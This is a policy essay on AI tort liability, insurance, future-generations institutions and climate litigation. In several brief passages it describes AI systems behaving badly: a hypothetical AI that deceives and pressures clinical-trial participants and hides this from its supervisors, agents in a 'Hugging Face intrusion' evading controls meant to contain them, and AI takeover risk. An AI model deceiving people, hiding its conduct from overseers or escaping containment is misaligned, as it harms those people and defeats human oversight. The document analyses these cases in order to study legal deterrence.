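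In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil points out that we will often be able to trace a harm from AI to a particular system and the people who built or ran it, whereas with climate change we can hardly ever trace a flood to a particular polluter. He therefore wants developers to pay for such harms through tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them or damage their property.

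Most tort claims require negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of an accident costing $200 million. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $2 million, so a developer who leaves it out is probably negligent and must compensate the victims if the accident happens. If the safeguard costs $3 million, leaving it out may be reasonable, and the victims bear the loss.

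Under strict liability, developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. US courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. Victims would not have to prove what reasonable care means for a technology that few judges understand. Developers would also have a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas negligence law only pushes them to adopt established ones.

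Strict liability could discourage useful innovation, because developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil replies that governments can reward the benefits directly, with grants or prizes, without letting developers impose risks on others for free.

Neither rule works for extreme harm. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $100 trillion in damage:

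Expected harm: $100 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $100 billion

Expected payout: $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

The firm can't pay more than it has, so it bears only 1% of the expected harm. A safeguard that costs $5 billion and removes the whole risk would benefit society far more than it costs, but the firm's shareholders would lose $4 billion by paying for it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation.

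### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's remedy is to make developers pay for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system has the job of running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

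0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

$2 billion ÷ 100 participants = $20 million each

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. Developers who expected such awards would have a reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, even though nobody could collect damages after one.

American law would have to change first. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, but they can't override the Supreme Court on the size of awards. The Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1, though Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples.

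Plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving the size of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator can require companies to isolate dangerous tests without knowing the exact probability of disaster, while a jury has to turn that probability into dollars. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times that of the forecasters with strong records. A similar disagreement between expert witnesses could mean an award of either $2 billion or $250 million.

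The remedy also depends on near misses being common. In the earlier example, a firm worth $1 trillion makes a risky decision with an expected harm of $100 billion. If that decision were certain to cause a near miss and a successful lawsuit, punitive damages of $100 billion would be enough. If the chance were one in ten, the award would have to be $1 trillion, the firm's entire value. If near misses were any rarer, the firm could not pay a large enough award. Weil accepts this limit but sees no strong reason to think near misses are unlikely.

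Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A company could train a model to avoid anything that would lead to a lawsuit, but leave in place whatever would make it dangerous once it was more capable. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that this is a real problem. He suggests that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large risk, so that developers save most by reducing both.

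The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of incident he has in mind, because the direct damage was limited but the agents had evaded controls meant to contain them. A court would still need to decide how much catastrophic risk the test had created, and the investigators' finding that the agents were mainly trying to understand a grading program would help the defence. The victim would also have to sue, but a company that depends on good relations with AI developers may prefer to settle privately, and then no jury would consider the larger risk.

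Liability would not cover some harms, however courts calculated damages. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model. Foreign rivals learn from it, which pushes a competitor to rush out a dangerous system. No court would hold the first company liable for what the competitor did. Developers could also move abroad, or a government could take them over.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

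Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer would not be allowed to deploy a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover it alone. Even a reckless developer would have to satisfy a more cautious insurer, which would probably want to audit the developer's safeguards. Premiums would also make the developer pay for the risk before any accident. However, a duty that begins at deployment would not cover accidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

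Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. They have no past AI catastrophes from which to set premiums. They also rely on customers not all suffering losses at once, and one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of them on the same day. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Any policy would also have a limit, so an insurer that covers the first $10 billion of damage would have no financial reason to prevent the next $10 trillion.

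One way to provide more cover is to make an industry share its members' liability. The US has done this for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of a reactor bears all liability for nuclear damage to the public and has to give up most legal defences after a severe release. The money comes in layers, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

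| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners pay into the pool only if the damage from an accident exceeds the private insurance, which has never happened. Their payments are capped at $24.7 million per reactor each year. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The annual premium for a site with one reactor is now about $1.1 million.

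The act guarantees money for victims but does less to deter accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The act would cap liability for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion, leaving Congress to decide about the rest. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Owners also contribute the same amount to the pool for every reactor, so being careless doesn't increase what they pay into it.

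Sharing liability can give companies a reason to monitor one another. After Three Mile Island, the owners of American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors assess each plant and compare it with the best in the industry. Shared liability was probably not the main motive, since the owners also feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing one another's disasters, but they are much more secretive, and competition law may limit what information they can share.

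The small number of AI developers is another obstacle to such a pool. Five developers would have to pledge $18 billion each to cover damage on the scale of Fukushima, and a pool can't cover a disaster that bankrupts all its members at once. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have nevertheless suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model for AI. Weil objects to limiting liability, because developers would no longer bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He argues that regulators know what rules make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write equivalent rules for highly capable AI. This is a good reason not to copy the cap, but a pool would still provide more money for victims if each member's own liability were uncapped.

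### AI liability law in the EU and the US

In the EU, the main change is the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity would make the defect very hard for the victim to prove.

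The directive has gaps that matter for extreme risks. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. Manufacturers can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they released the product, and some of the most serious dangers of AI may be undiscoverable at release. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts in some cases presume a link between a developer's fault and the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it.

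In the US, liability for AI depends mainly on state law, and victims usually have to prove negligence or a defective product. Whether AI software counts as a product is still unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Since that month, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

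Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal product liability law for AI, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. Neither the European directive nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York require developers to carry liability insurance.

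## Commissioners, assemblies and chambers for future generations

Prices, lawsuits and insurance rely on somebody who can demand payment for a harm. Unborn people can't sue, vote or lobby, so some governments have set up future-generations bodies, which are public offices, committees or assemblies appointed to represent them. In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, Rose (2024) searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 such bodies with regular access to a government or parliament. Nearly all can only advise. Two could also delay decisions, but both have lost that power, and no country has tried a permanent veto.

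The table orders the main designs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Body | Who chooses the members | What triggers action | What it can do | If others ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Parties in parliament | A government report, once per term | Reply and propose resolutions | Nothing happens unless parliament passes a resolution |
| Welsh commissioner, since 2016 | The Welsh government | The commissioner's own decision to advise or review | Request information and recommend changes | The public body must publish its reasons |
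| Israel's commissioner, 2001–2006 | The speaker of parliament, from a committee's shortlist | A bill that could affect future generations | Hold up the bill while preparing an opinion | Parliament could pass the bill anyway |
| Hungary's ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Two thirds of parliament | A complaint, a draft law or damage to the environment | Investigate, suspend harmful regulations and ask courts to review laws | Authorities or courts settled the dispute |
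| John and MacAskill's second chamber (proposed) | A lottery | Every bill | Reject the bill | The bill fails |

### Advice in Finland

In the early 1990s the collapse of the Soviet Union helped push Finland into a severe economic crisis. Parliament responded by requiring the government to report on the country's long-term future, and in 1993 it set up the Committee for the Future to answer the report. The committee became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament, and they hold workshops and consult citizens as well as experts.

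The government now submits a report once per parliamentary term, and the committee writes a reply. If parliament passes a resolution proposed by the committee, it formally binds the government, which must report every year on what it has done. However, the reply usually comes late in the term, when the government has little time left to act. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026), a collection of fact sheets from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, adds that the committee works by consensus and rarely proposes anything that would challenge the government. It describes the committee's influence on particular laws as indirect and weak. The committee may matter more for how politicians think, since two long-serving members later became prime minister.

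The committee does not handle ordinary bills, so people rarely have a reason to abolish it. Other parliaments have copied the idea. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey et al., 2026) lists 19 parliamentary bodies of this general kind, including committees, commissioners and research institutes, of which 15 still operate.

A body can also be too weak to act. Malta has had a Guardian of Future Generations, a five-person commission, since 2012. All its members resigned in April 2015 because they lacked the resources to do their job, and the government did not replace them until December 2016. The guardian's annual budget is now €70,000, and the official reports often list no activities.

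### The Welsh act and the M4 relief road

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires most public bodies in Wales to set objectives that serve seven national goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales. They must also balance short-term needs against long-term ones. The Welsh government appoints a commissioner for seven years to advise them and monitor their progress. A public body may refuse the commissioner's recommendation for a good reason or choose another course, but it must publish its explanation. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, used her formal power of review twice.

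In the year to March 2025, the commissioner's office gave advice and support 540 times, trained or addressed 2,400 people and analysed 238 objectives. These figures don't measure whether any hospital or council made a different decision as a result. The Auditor General for Wales concluded in 2025 that the act was influencing planning and daily work but "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended", and that some public bodies had hardly considered it.

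The best evidence of a changed decision comes from the M4 motorway. The Welsh government planned to spend £1.4 billion on 22.5 km of new road around Newport. Howe argued that the road was incompatible with the act and that the money would do more good in public transport, because a quarter of Welsh families have no car. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road, and Averchenkova and colleagues report that he publicly confirmed that the act was important to the decision.

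It is unclear whether Drakeford would have built the road without the act. He said that the government could not afford it, which would have been enough to stop it, and that he would have refused anyway because of the damage to protected wetlands. The planning inspector had heard the commissioner's objections at a public inquiry and still recommended the road. The act therefore allowed either decision, though it gave a minister with doubts a legal argument for cancelling. The effect may have gone beyond one road, because the Welsh transport plan no longer treats new roads as the default.

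### The power to delay in Israel and Hungary

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001, on the initiative of one member from a small party. The speaker appointed Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, for a five-year term. His office received all draft laws except confidential ones. If he found that a bill clearly affected future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him to give his opinion. He decided how long he needed to prepare, so he could delay the bill. This gave him a strong bargaining position on budget laws, which have deadlines.

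With at most four staff, Shoham's office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. He helped bring about a law against air pollution, and he informally threatened to use his power of delay to secure a law bringing disabled children into ordinary schools. The Knesset might have passed some of these laws without him, but 93 is a remarkable number for such a small office.

Shoham used the power of delay sparingly, since a simple majority could abolish his post. Members of the Knesset still complained about the cost and about his interference in committee work. They left the post vacant when his term ended in 2006 and formally abolished it in 2010.

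Hungary's ombudsman had even broader powers but a narrower focus, the environment. Campaigners had wanted an office for intergenerational justice in general, but they accepted this focus to win enough votes. Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp as the first ombudsman in May 2008. He had 35 staff, most of them lawyers. He could demand confidential information from companies and enter sites to prevent irreversible damage. When he recommended a remedy, the recipient had to reply within 30 days. He could also suspend a regulation that harmed the environment until officials had reviewed whether it was legal.

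In Fülöp's first 18 months, his office dealt with 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. It stopped a change to a Budapest district's development plan that would have covered more land with buildings and roads, and it made a factory comply with noise limits. The office did change decisions, though mostly local ones.

Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution the following year. It made the ombudsman a deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and he needed the Commissioner's agreement to use most of his powers. Fülöp resigned in 2012, but the deputy's post still exists.

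### Do strong bodies always fall?

John and MacAskill conclude from the cases of Israel and Hungary that bodies with a veto or a similar power are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle, so they recommend starting with weaker reforms. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) examined this claim using eight independent bodies, four of which had been dismantled. Rose gave each body a point for every formal feature that could help it influence decisions, such as access to courts or a basis in law, up to 21 points.

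Hungary's ombudsman scored 19 for strength and Israel's commissioner 15, and neither lasted. The Welsh commissioner, which scored 12, and the Hungarian deputy, which scored 13, still exist. But France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations scored only 6 and lasted from 1993 to 1995. Its president resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests, and nobody replaced him. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, another weak body, closed in 2011 after a change of government. Rose suggests that bodies of medium strength last longest, but he warns that a single case can greatly affect the results.

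A simple calculation shows how little eight cases can prove. Rose classes three of the eight as strong, and two of those three fell. Suppose that strength made no difference and chance alone decided which four of the eight would fall. There are 70 possible sets of four, and 35 of them include at least two of the strong bodies:

35 ÷ 70 = 50%

The pattern would therefore appear by chance half the time. The two highest scores would both fall in 15 of the 70 sets, or about 21%, by chance alone.

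The Israeli case gives John and MacAskill some support, because members of the Knesset complained specifically about the commissioner's power. Hungary is a weaker example, because Orbán's coalition merged other specialised ombudsmen into the same office and so might have removed Fülöp's independence even if he had been less powerful. All four closures came near a change of government, which suggests that a new majority endangers both strong and weak bodies.

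How long a body survives is also an incomplete measure of its success. A body that changes ten decisions a year and lasts five years achieves as much as one that changes two a year and lasts 25. Israel and Hungary both created strong bodies during hard economic times, so the fear that short-sighted parliaments will never do so seems exaggerated.

Rose and Hoffmann propose judging these institutions by four criteria: whether they influence decisions, whether a government could realistically introduce them, whether they can justify acting for future people, and whether they can outlast political change. In a 2023 cross-country comparison, Moritz von Knebel describes a conflict between two of these aims, because a body needs enough power to be effective but may look undemocratic if it has too much. One compromise is to require the government to consider the body's advice at fixed stages and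 publicly explain any decision to reject it. Wales already does part of this, and Averchenkova and colleagues recommend the approach based on experience with climate advisers such as the UK's Climate Change Committee.

### Assemblies chosen by lottery

In a citizens' assembly, organisers use a lottery to choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the question and vote on recommendations. They don't face re-election or need campaign money, so two of the usual causes of short-termism don't apply to them.

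Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a chair. Its best-known recommendation was to lift the constitutional ban on abortion, which 66% of voters approved in a 2018 referendum. On climate change, 80% of members said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, and the government's 2019 climate plan included a steep rise in the carbon tax. Members also voted by 89% to recommend taxing greenhouse gas emissions from farming, but no Irish government has done so. The assembly could make a carbon tax easier to defend, but it couldn't overcome opposition from the powerful farming industry.

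In 2019, France's climate convention asked 150 citizens to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or ministers, but he immediately rejected three. When the news site Reporterre checked the rest in 2021, it found the government had taken up about 10% of the proposals as written and weakened another 37%. For example, the convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. The government claimed a much higher share because it counted partial measures. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

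John and MacAskill would make such assemblies permanent and give them an explicit duty to represent future generations. A futures assembly would have 50 to 250 members, who would serve for about two years with pay similar to a legislator's. It would choose its own topics and call its own experts. Its advice would not bind the government, but John and MacAskill expect that ignoring it would damage a government's reputation. The French case gives reason to doubt this, because Macron broke a very public promise and still won re-election in 2022.

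A lottery also doesn't guarantee a representative assembly. Most people invited decline, and those who accept may care more about the subject than their neighbours do. The organisers can also influence the result through their choice of experts and questions.

### Speaking as a resident of 2060

Citizens in an assembly still see problems from the perspective of the present. In Future Design, a method that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others developed in Japan, some participants imagine that they live in the future and argue from that perspective.

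Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory for *Negotiating with the Future* (2017). Groups of three played one after another, and each group stood for a generation. A group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group. Suppose that five groups play in turn:

All take the larger sum: 3,600 + 2,700 + 1,800 + 900 + 0 = 9,000 yen

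All take the smaller sum: 5 × 2,700 = 13,500 yen

In the experiment, each group that chose the larger sum gained 900 yen, and every later group lost 900. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller sum. When the researchers asked one of the three members to speak for the later groups, the share rose to 60%.

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried something similar with real policies in 2015. Some groups of residents planned for 2060 from a present-day viewpoint, while others imagined they were already living in 2060. The groups then negotiated a common list of measures. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than half of the measures on the final list came from the imaginary future residents, who were more willing to propose difficult, long-term projects.

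These results are promising, but the laboratory sums were small and only a few groups took part in Yahaba. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped for. Nobody yet knows whether the effect would last through months of bargaining over a national budget, with lobbyists and party leaders involved. But the method is cheap, and a parliamentary committee could try it without a change in the law.

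### A second chamber and new voting rules

John and MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is a parliament with two chambers. The lower house would represent people alive today, and the upper house would represent everyone who comes later. Either could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. A lottery would select the upper house's members from eligible citizens, and perhaps some from experts in different fields.

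The upper house would agree on measurable long-term targets with an independent research body. Decades later, officials would set the retired members' pensions according to how far the country had met those targets, or the upper house of that time would set the pensions instead. Its members would know that a later house would judge them in turn, which would give each generation of members a reason to think about the next. John and MacAskill suggest an age limit so that members would probably live long enough to collect. They call the proposal speculative and say it would need a culture more concerned with the long term than any country has now.

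The pensions would encourage members to care about the targets, which may differ from what matters most. Suppose a member can expect a pension of $50,000 a year if the country meets its targets. A law that cuts the risk of human extinction before the pension is paid from 1% to 0.5% raises the expected pension by only about $250 a year. Getting the research body to accept an easier target might raise the expected pension by $5,000. Members would also want to stay alive, but members of existing parliaments already have that incentive.

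A veto also works only against new laws. The upper house could stop the government from opening a coalfield, but it couldn't introduce a carbon tax without the lower house. Much of the danger from climate change and AI comes from what companies do when parliament passes no law.

The same limit applies to submajority rules, which the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed. A minority of legislators, such as one third, could demand a referendum on a bill that might harm future generations, or delay it until experts had examined it, a court had ruled on it or voters had elected a new parliament. Some parliaments already let minorities decide procedural matters, but none has tried this wider version. Ekeli recognises that a minority might use the rule to block bills it dislikes for other reasons. An opposition party with a third of the seats could delay a carbon price, for example, by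 claiming to protect future workers.

Another proposal, often called Demeny voting after the demographer Paul Demeny, would give parents extra votes to cast on behalf of children too young to vote. In Germany, more than 40% of eligible voters are over 60. If parents cast 20 extra votes for every 100 that adults have now, a 40% share would fall to 33%. John and MacAskill list the idea only as a subject for further research. Hungary's governing coalition considered extra votes for mothers in 2011 but dropped the plan.

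Parents might vote twice for what they already wanted. The rule also breaks the principle of one vote per adult, and it does nothing directly for people not yet born. But a child born this year will be 74 in 2100, so even a parent who thinks only of that child has some reason to care about the rest of the century.

### Who can speak for the unborn?

All these designs face the objection that future people can't choose their delegates or dismiss them. Voters can remove a politician who serves them badly, but a commissioner can claim that future people want almost anything. One answer is that we already appoint guardians for young children, who don't choose them either. But a court can remove a bad guardian and the child may complain later, whereas it might take a century to judge a commissioner's work.

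Living voters can at least decide whether they want such a body. In a 2024 survey of people in six countries (Fairbrother, in *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*), support was above 75%, according to Averchenkova and colleagues. But it is easy to support an idea in a survey, and this approval is a stronger justification for an adviser than for a chamber that can overrule elected politicians.

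Future people's interests also conflict. A nuclear power station could supply clean electricity to people born in 2040 and leave radioactive waste to people born in 3040. Faster progress in AI might cure the diseases of one generation while increasing the risk of a takeover that harms all later ones. Shoham tried to avoid choosing between generations by protecting the widest range of options for all of them. This is a sensible rule for drinking water or farmland, which almost everybody will need, but it gives less guidance when protecting one option means giving up another.

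The physicist Jess Riedel raised a further problem with John and MacAskill's proposals, drawing on public choice theory, a branch of economics that assumes officials respond to their own incentives as other people do. The appointees would get their salaries, budgets and next jobs from people alive now, so they would have reason to please those people, whatever their official duties.

There is some evidence for Riedel's criticism. The Welsh government appoints the commissioner who monitors it and must approve the size of the commissioner's staff. Shoham refrained from using his strongest power in order to protect his office. Both offices spent much of their time on causes that help people already alive, such as children's health in Israel and the Welsh language. These causes may benefit later generations too, and Shoham had been asked to speak for today's children as well, but they are also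 the causes most likely to win allies. Advisers could still be useful, since we can check their published advice against the evidence. The criticism is a stronger argument against giving appointees a veto, because a lobby would gain much more by capturing them.

### The UN, the EU and AI

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments promise to take later generations into account. They plan to review their progress at a high-level meeting in the session that begins in 2028. The declaration is not legally binding, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. The School of International Futures (SOIF 2024) wrote a handbook for officials who want to put it into practice. Howe, the former Welsh commissioner, co-signed the handbook's foreword.

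The European Union has had a Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness since December 2024. Glenn Micallef, who holds the post, is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. He belongs to the EU's executive, unlike the independent commissioners in Wales and Israel, so he can help draft policy but is poorly placed to criticise it. In 2025 the European Commission also asked a panel of randomly chosen citizens for recommendations on fairness between generations.

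Future-generations bodies have done very little about AI takeover. Finland's committee has published reports on AI and humanoid robots, and in 2021 its members questioned the language model GPT-3 at a hearing. In Britain, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations has discussed extreme risks from AI, but such groups are informal and have no power over bills. None of these bodies has had authority over frontier AI companies.

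Hungary's ombudsman could demand confidential records, enter a site and suspend a harmful activity, and these powers would be the most useful for overseeing AI. An official who had them might have acted on the early warnings at OpenAI in 2026. But the ombudsman's office needed lawyers and scientists who understood pollution, and an equivalent office for AI would need engineers who could follow what hundreds of agents were doing.

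## Courts and constitutional duties to the future

Hungary's ombudsman could ask courts to review laws on behalf of people not yet born. Citizens in many countries have brought similar cases, mostly over climate change. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, cites a 2025 count of at least 2,967 climate cases in 60 countries. According to the Grantham Research Institute's *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation* (2025), 276 cases reached supreme or constitutional courts between 2015 and 2024, and more than 80% of these had government defendants.

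Suppose a farmer sues her government for doing too little about drought. She needs standing, the right to bring the case, which courts usually give only to people affected more directly than the general public. She must identify a legal duty on the government to act, such as a constitutional duty to protect life. She must prove causation, meaning that the government's failure contributes to her droughts, even though most of the carbon dioxide came from other countries. She must also ask for a remedy that a court can order. For example, a court can cancel a coal mine's permit, whereas it can't easily design an energy policy.

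### From a carbon budget to later freedoms

In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overcame these obstacles in an unusual way. The case, *Neubauer*, was named after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer and concerned the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The act required Germany to cut its emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030. For later years, it only required the government to set further limits in 2025.

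Because warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, a temperature limit implies a budget for future ones. Germany's official environmental advisers started from the global budget that gives a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75 °C. They gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population, which left 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. In the *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, the judges compared this with the roughly 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that the act allowed up to 2030, of which about 88% would be carbon dioxide:

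7 billion × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 billion tonnes

6.7 billion − 6.2 billion = 0.5 billion tonnes left after 2030

The judges put the remainder at less than 1 billion tonnes and said it would barely last another year.

The judges did not strike down the 2030 target on the ground that it would use up the carbon budget, because the size of the budget was too uncertain. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower the global budget by 400 billion tonnes, when the budget for 1.5 °C was only 420 billion. They also found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health, since parliament had a plan to reach net-zero emissions.

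The claimants won because the act threatened their future freedom. Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations, and the judges read this as a duty to reach climate neutrality. That duty implies a limited emissions budget, and each tonne the state allows today leaves less of it for later. Almost everything people do, including heating and travel, still causes emissions, so a government that had nearly exhausted the budget by 2030 might have to restrict all of it drastically. The judges held that parliament had violated the claimants' rights by pushing so much of the burden past 2030 without planning how to spread it.

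This reasoning makes causation much easier to prove. The claimants didn't have to link German emissions to any particular flood, because they complained of future restrictions that would follow from German law. The judges also addressed the objection that Germany, with 2% of global carbon dioxide emissions, can't stop climate change alone. They answered that a country that depends on other countries' cooperation must not give them a reason to do less.

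The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that individuals could sue but two environmental associations could not. The judges did not decide whether Germany owes any duty to the claimants who lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. They ordered parliament only to settle, by the end of 2022, how it would set emissions targets for the years after 2030.

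Germany's parliament went further than the court required. Within two months of the ruling's publication, it raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and moved climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, according to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*. Some politicians, including the environment minister, welcomed the ruling as a way to build support for stronger cuts. But Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens have sued again, arguing that the government has since reversed parts of the reform.

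### Four cases and the hurdles that decided them

| Case and final or main ruling | Who sued | Deciding hurdle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda*, Netherlands, 2019 | A foundation, with 886 citizens | Remedy | The state had to cut emissions by 25% |
| *Juliana*, United States, 2020 | 21 young people | Remedy | The court dismissed the case |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen*, European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | An association of older Swiss women, and four individuals | Standing | The association won and the individuals lost |
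| *Held*, Montana, 2024 | 16 young people | Duty | The state lost |

In *Urgenda*, the Dutch government argued that judges may not order politicians to make laws. The Supreme Court replied that the order set only a minimum cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2020, and that politicians could choose how to achieve it. Dutch emissions fell by about the required 25%, partly because of the pandemic.

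The young Americans in *Juliana* asked for a court order requiring a federal plan to phase out fossil fuels. An appeals court accepted that climate change had injured some of them and that they had enough evidence that government policy contributed. But two of the three judges held that no court could design and supervise such a plan. Although the claimants lost, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later cited the decision in *Neubauer* to support its view that a state can't avoid responsibility by pointing to other countries' emissions.

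Few courts have copied the Dutch order, and most have worried that setting a target exceeds their role or their competence (Mayer 2026, *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*). In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights instead looked for serious gaps in Swiss climate policy, such as the lack of a carbon budget. It found that Switzerland was failing to protect private and family life, but left the choice of measures to Switzerland. It took the opposite position on standing from the German court, allowing the association to sue but not the four women, who had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing what the judgment required.

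The claimants in *Held* had the clearest legal text, because Montana's constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment and obliges the state to maintain it for present and future generations. Axios' *From the Hague to Helena, climate court cases seek to spur action* (2024) reports that the state supreme court ruled for them by six votes to one and directed agencies to consider the greenhouse gas emissions of proposed projects. The remedy was easy to order because the judges only had to strike down a law that had stopped agencies from considering those emissions. Agencies can still approve a project after considering its emissions.

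### Do constitutional clauses change anything?

*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, 2021) found that about two in five of the world's constitutions mention future generations. Some of these mentions are in preambles, which courts may treat as unenforceable statements of principle.

Courts have relied partly on these clauses to decide a few cases. Hungary's constitution, like Germany's and Montana's, has such a clause, which obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations. The country's Constitutional Court relied on this duty in 2018 to block a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit. In 2020, the court linked the clause to the right to water (Debisso and Szabó 2021, *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*).

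A constitutional clause protecting future generations is not enough if judges defer to parliament. Norway's constitution has such a clause for the environment, yet in 2020 its Supreme Court upheld licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea. The court said it could overrule parliament on such a question only if parliament had grossly neglected its duty. Germany adopted its clause in 1994, 27 years before the *Neubauer* ruling.

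Statistical evidence is thin. Chris Jeffords and Lanse Minkler reported in 2016 that countries with environmental rights in their constitutions scored better on an index of environmental performance. They tried to account for the possibility that countries already more committed to the environment are more likely to adopt such rights, but this is hard to rule out. They also studied environmental rights in general rather than clauses on future generations.

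Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed over 500 law professors in the English-speaking world for *Protecting Future Generations* (2021). On average, the professors thought that people in the far future should have much more legal protection than they have now. Most also saw a reasonable legal basis for giving future people standing in at least some cases. Professors who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer. Judges have been more cautious. The Supreme Court of the Philippines let children sue over logging on behalf of unborn generations in 1993, but the successful claimants in the cases above were living people or their associations.

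### The world court's opinion

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025 at the request of the UN General Assembly. A group of law students in the Pacific began the campaign for the opinion in 2019, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

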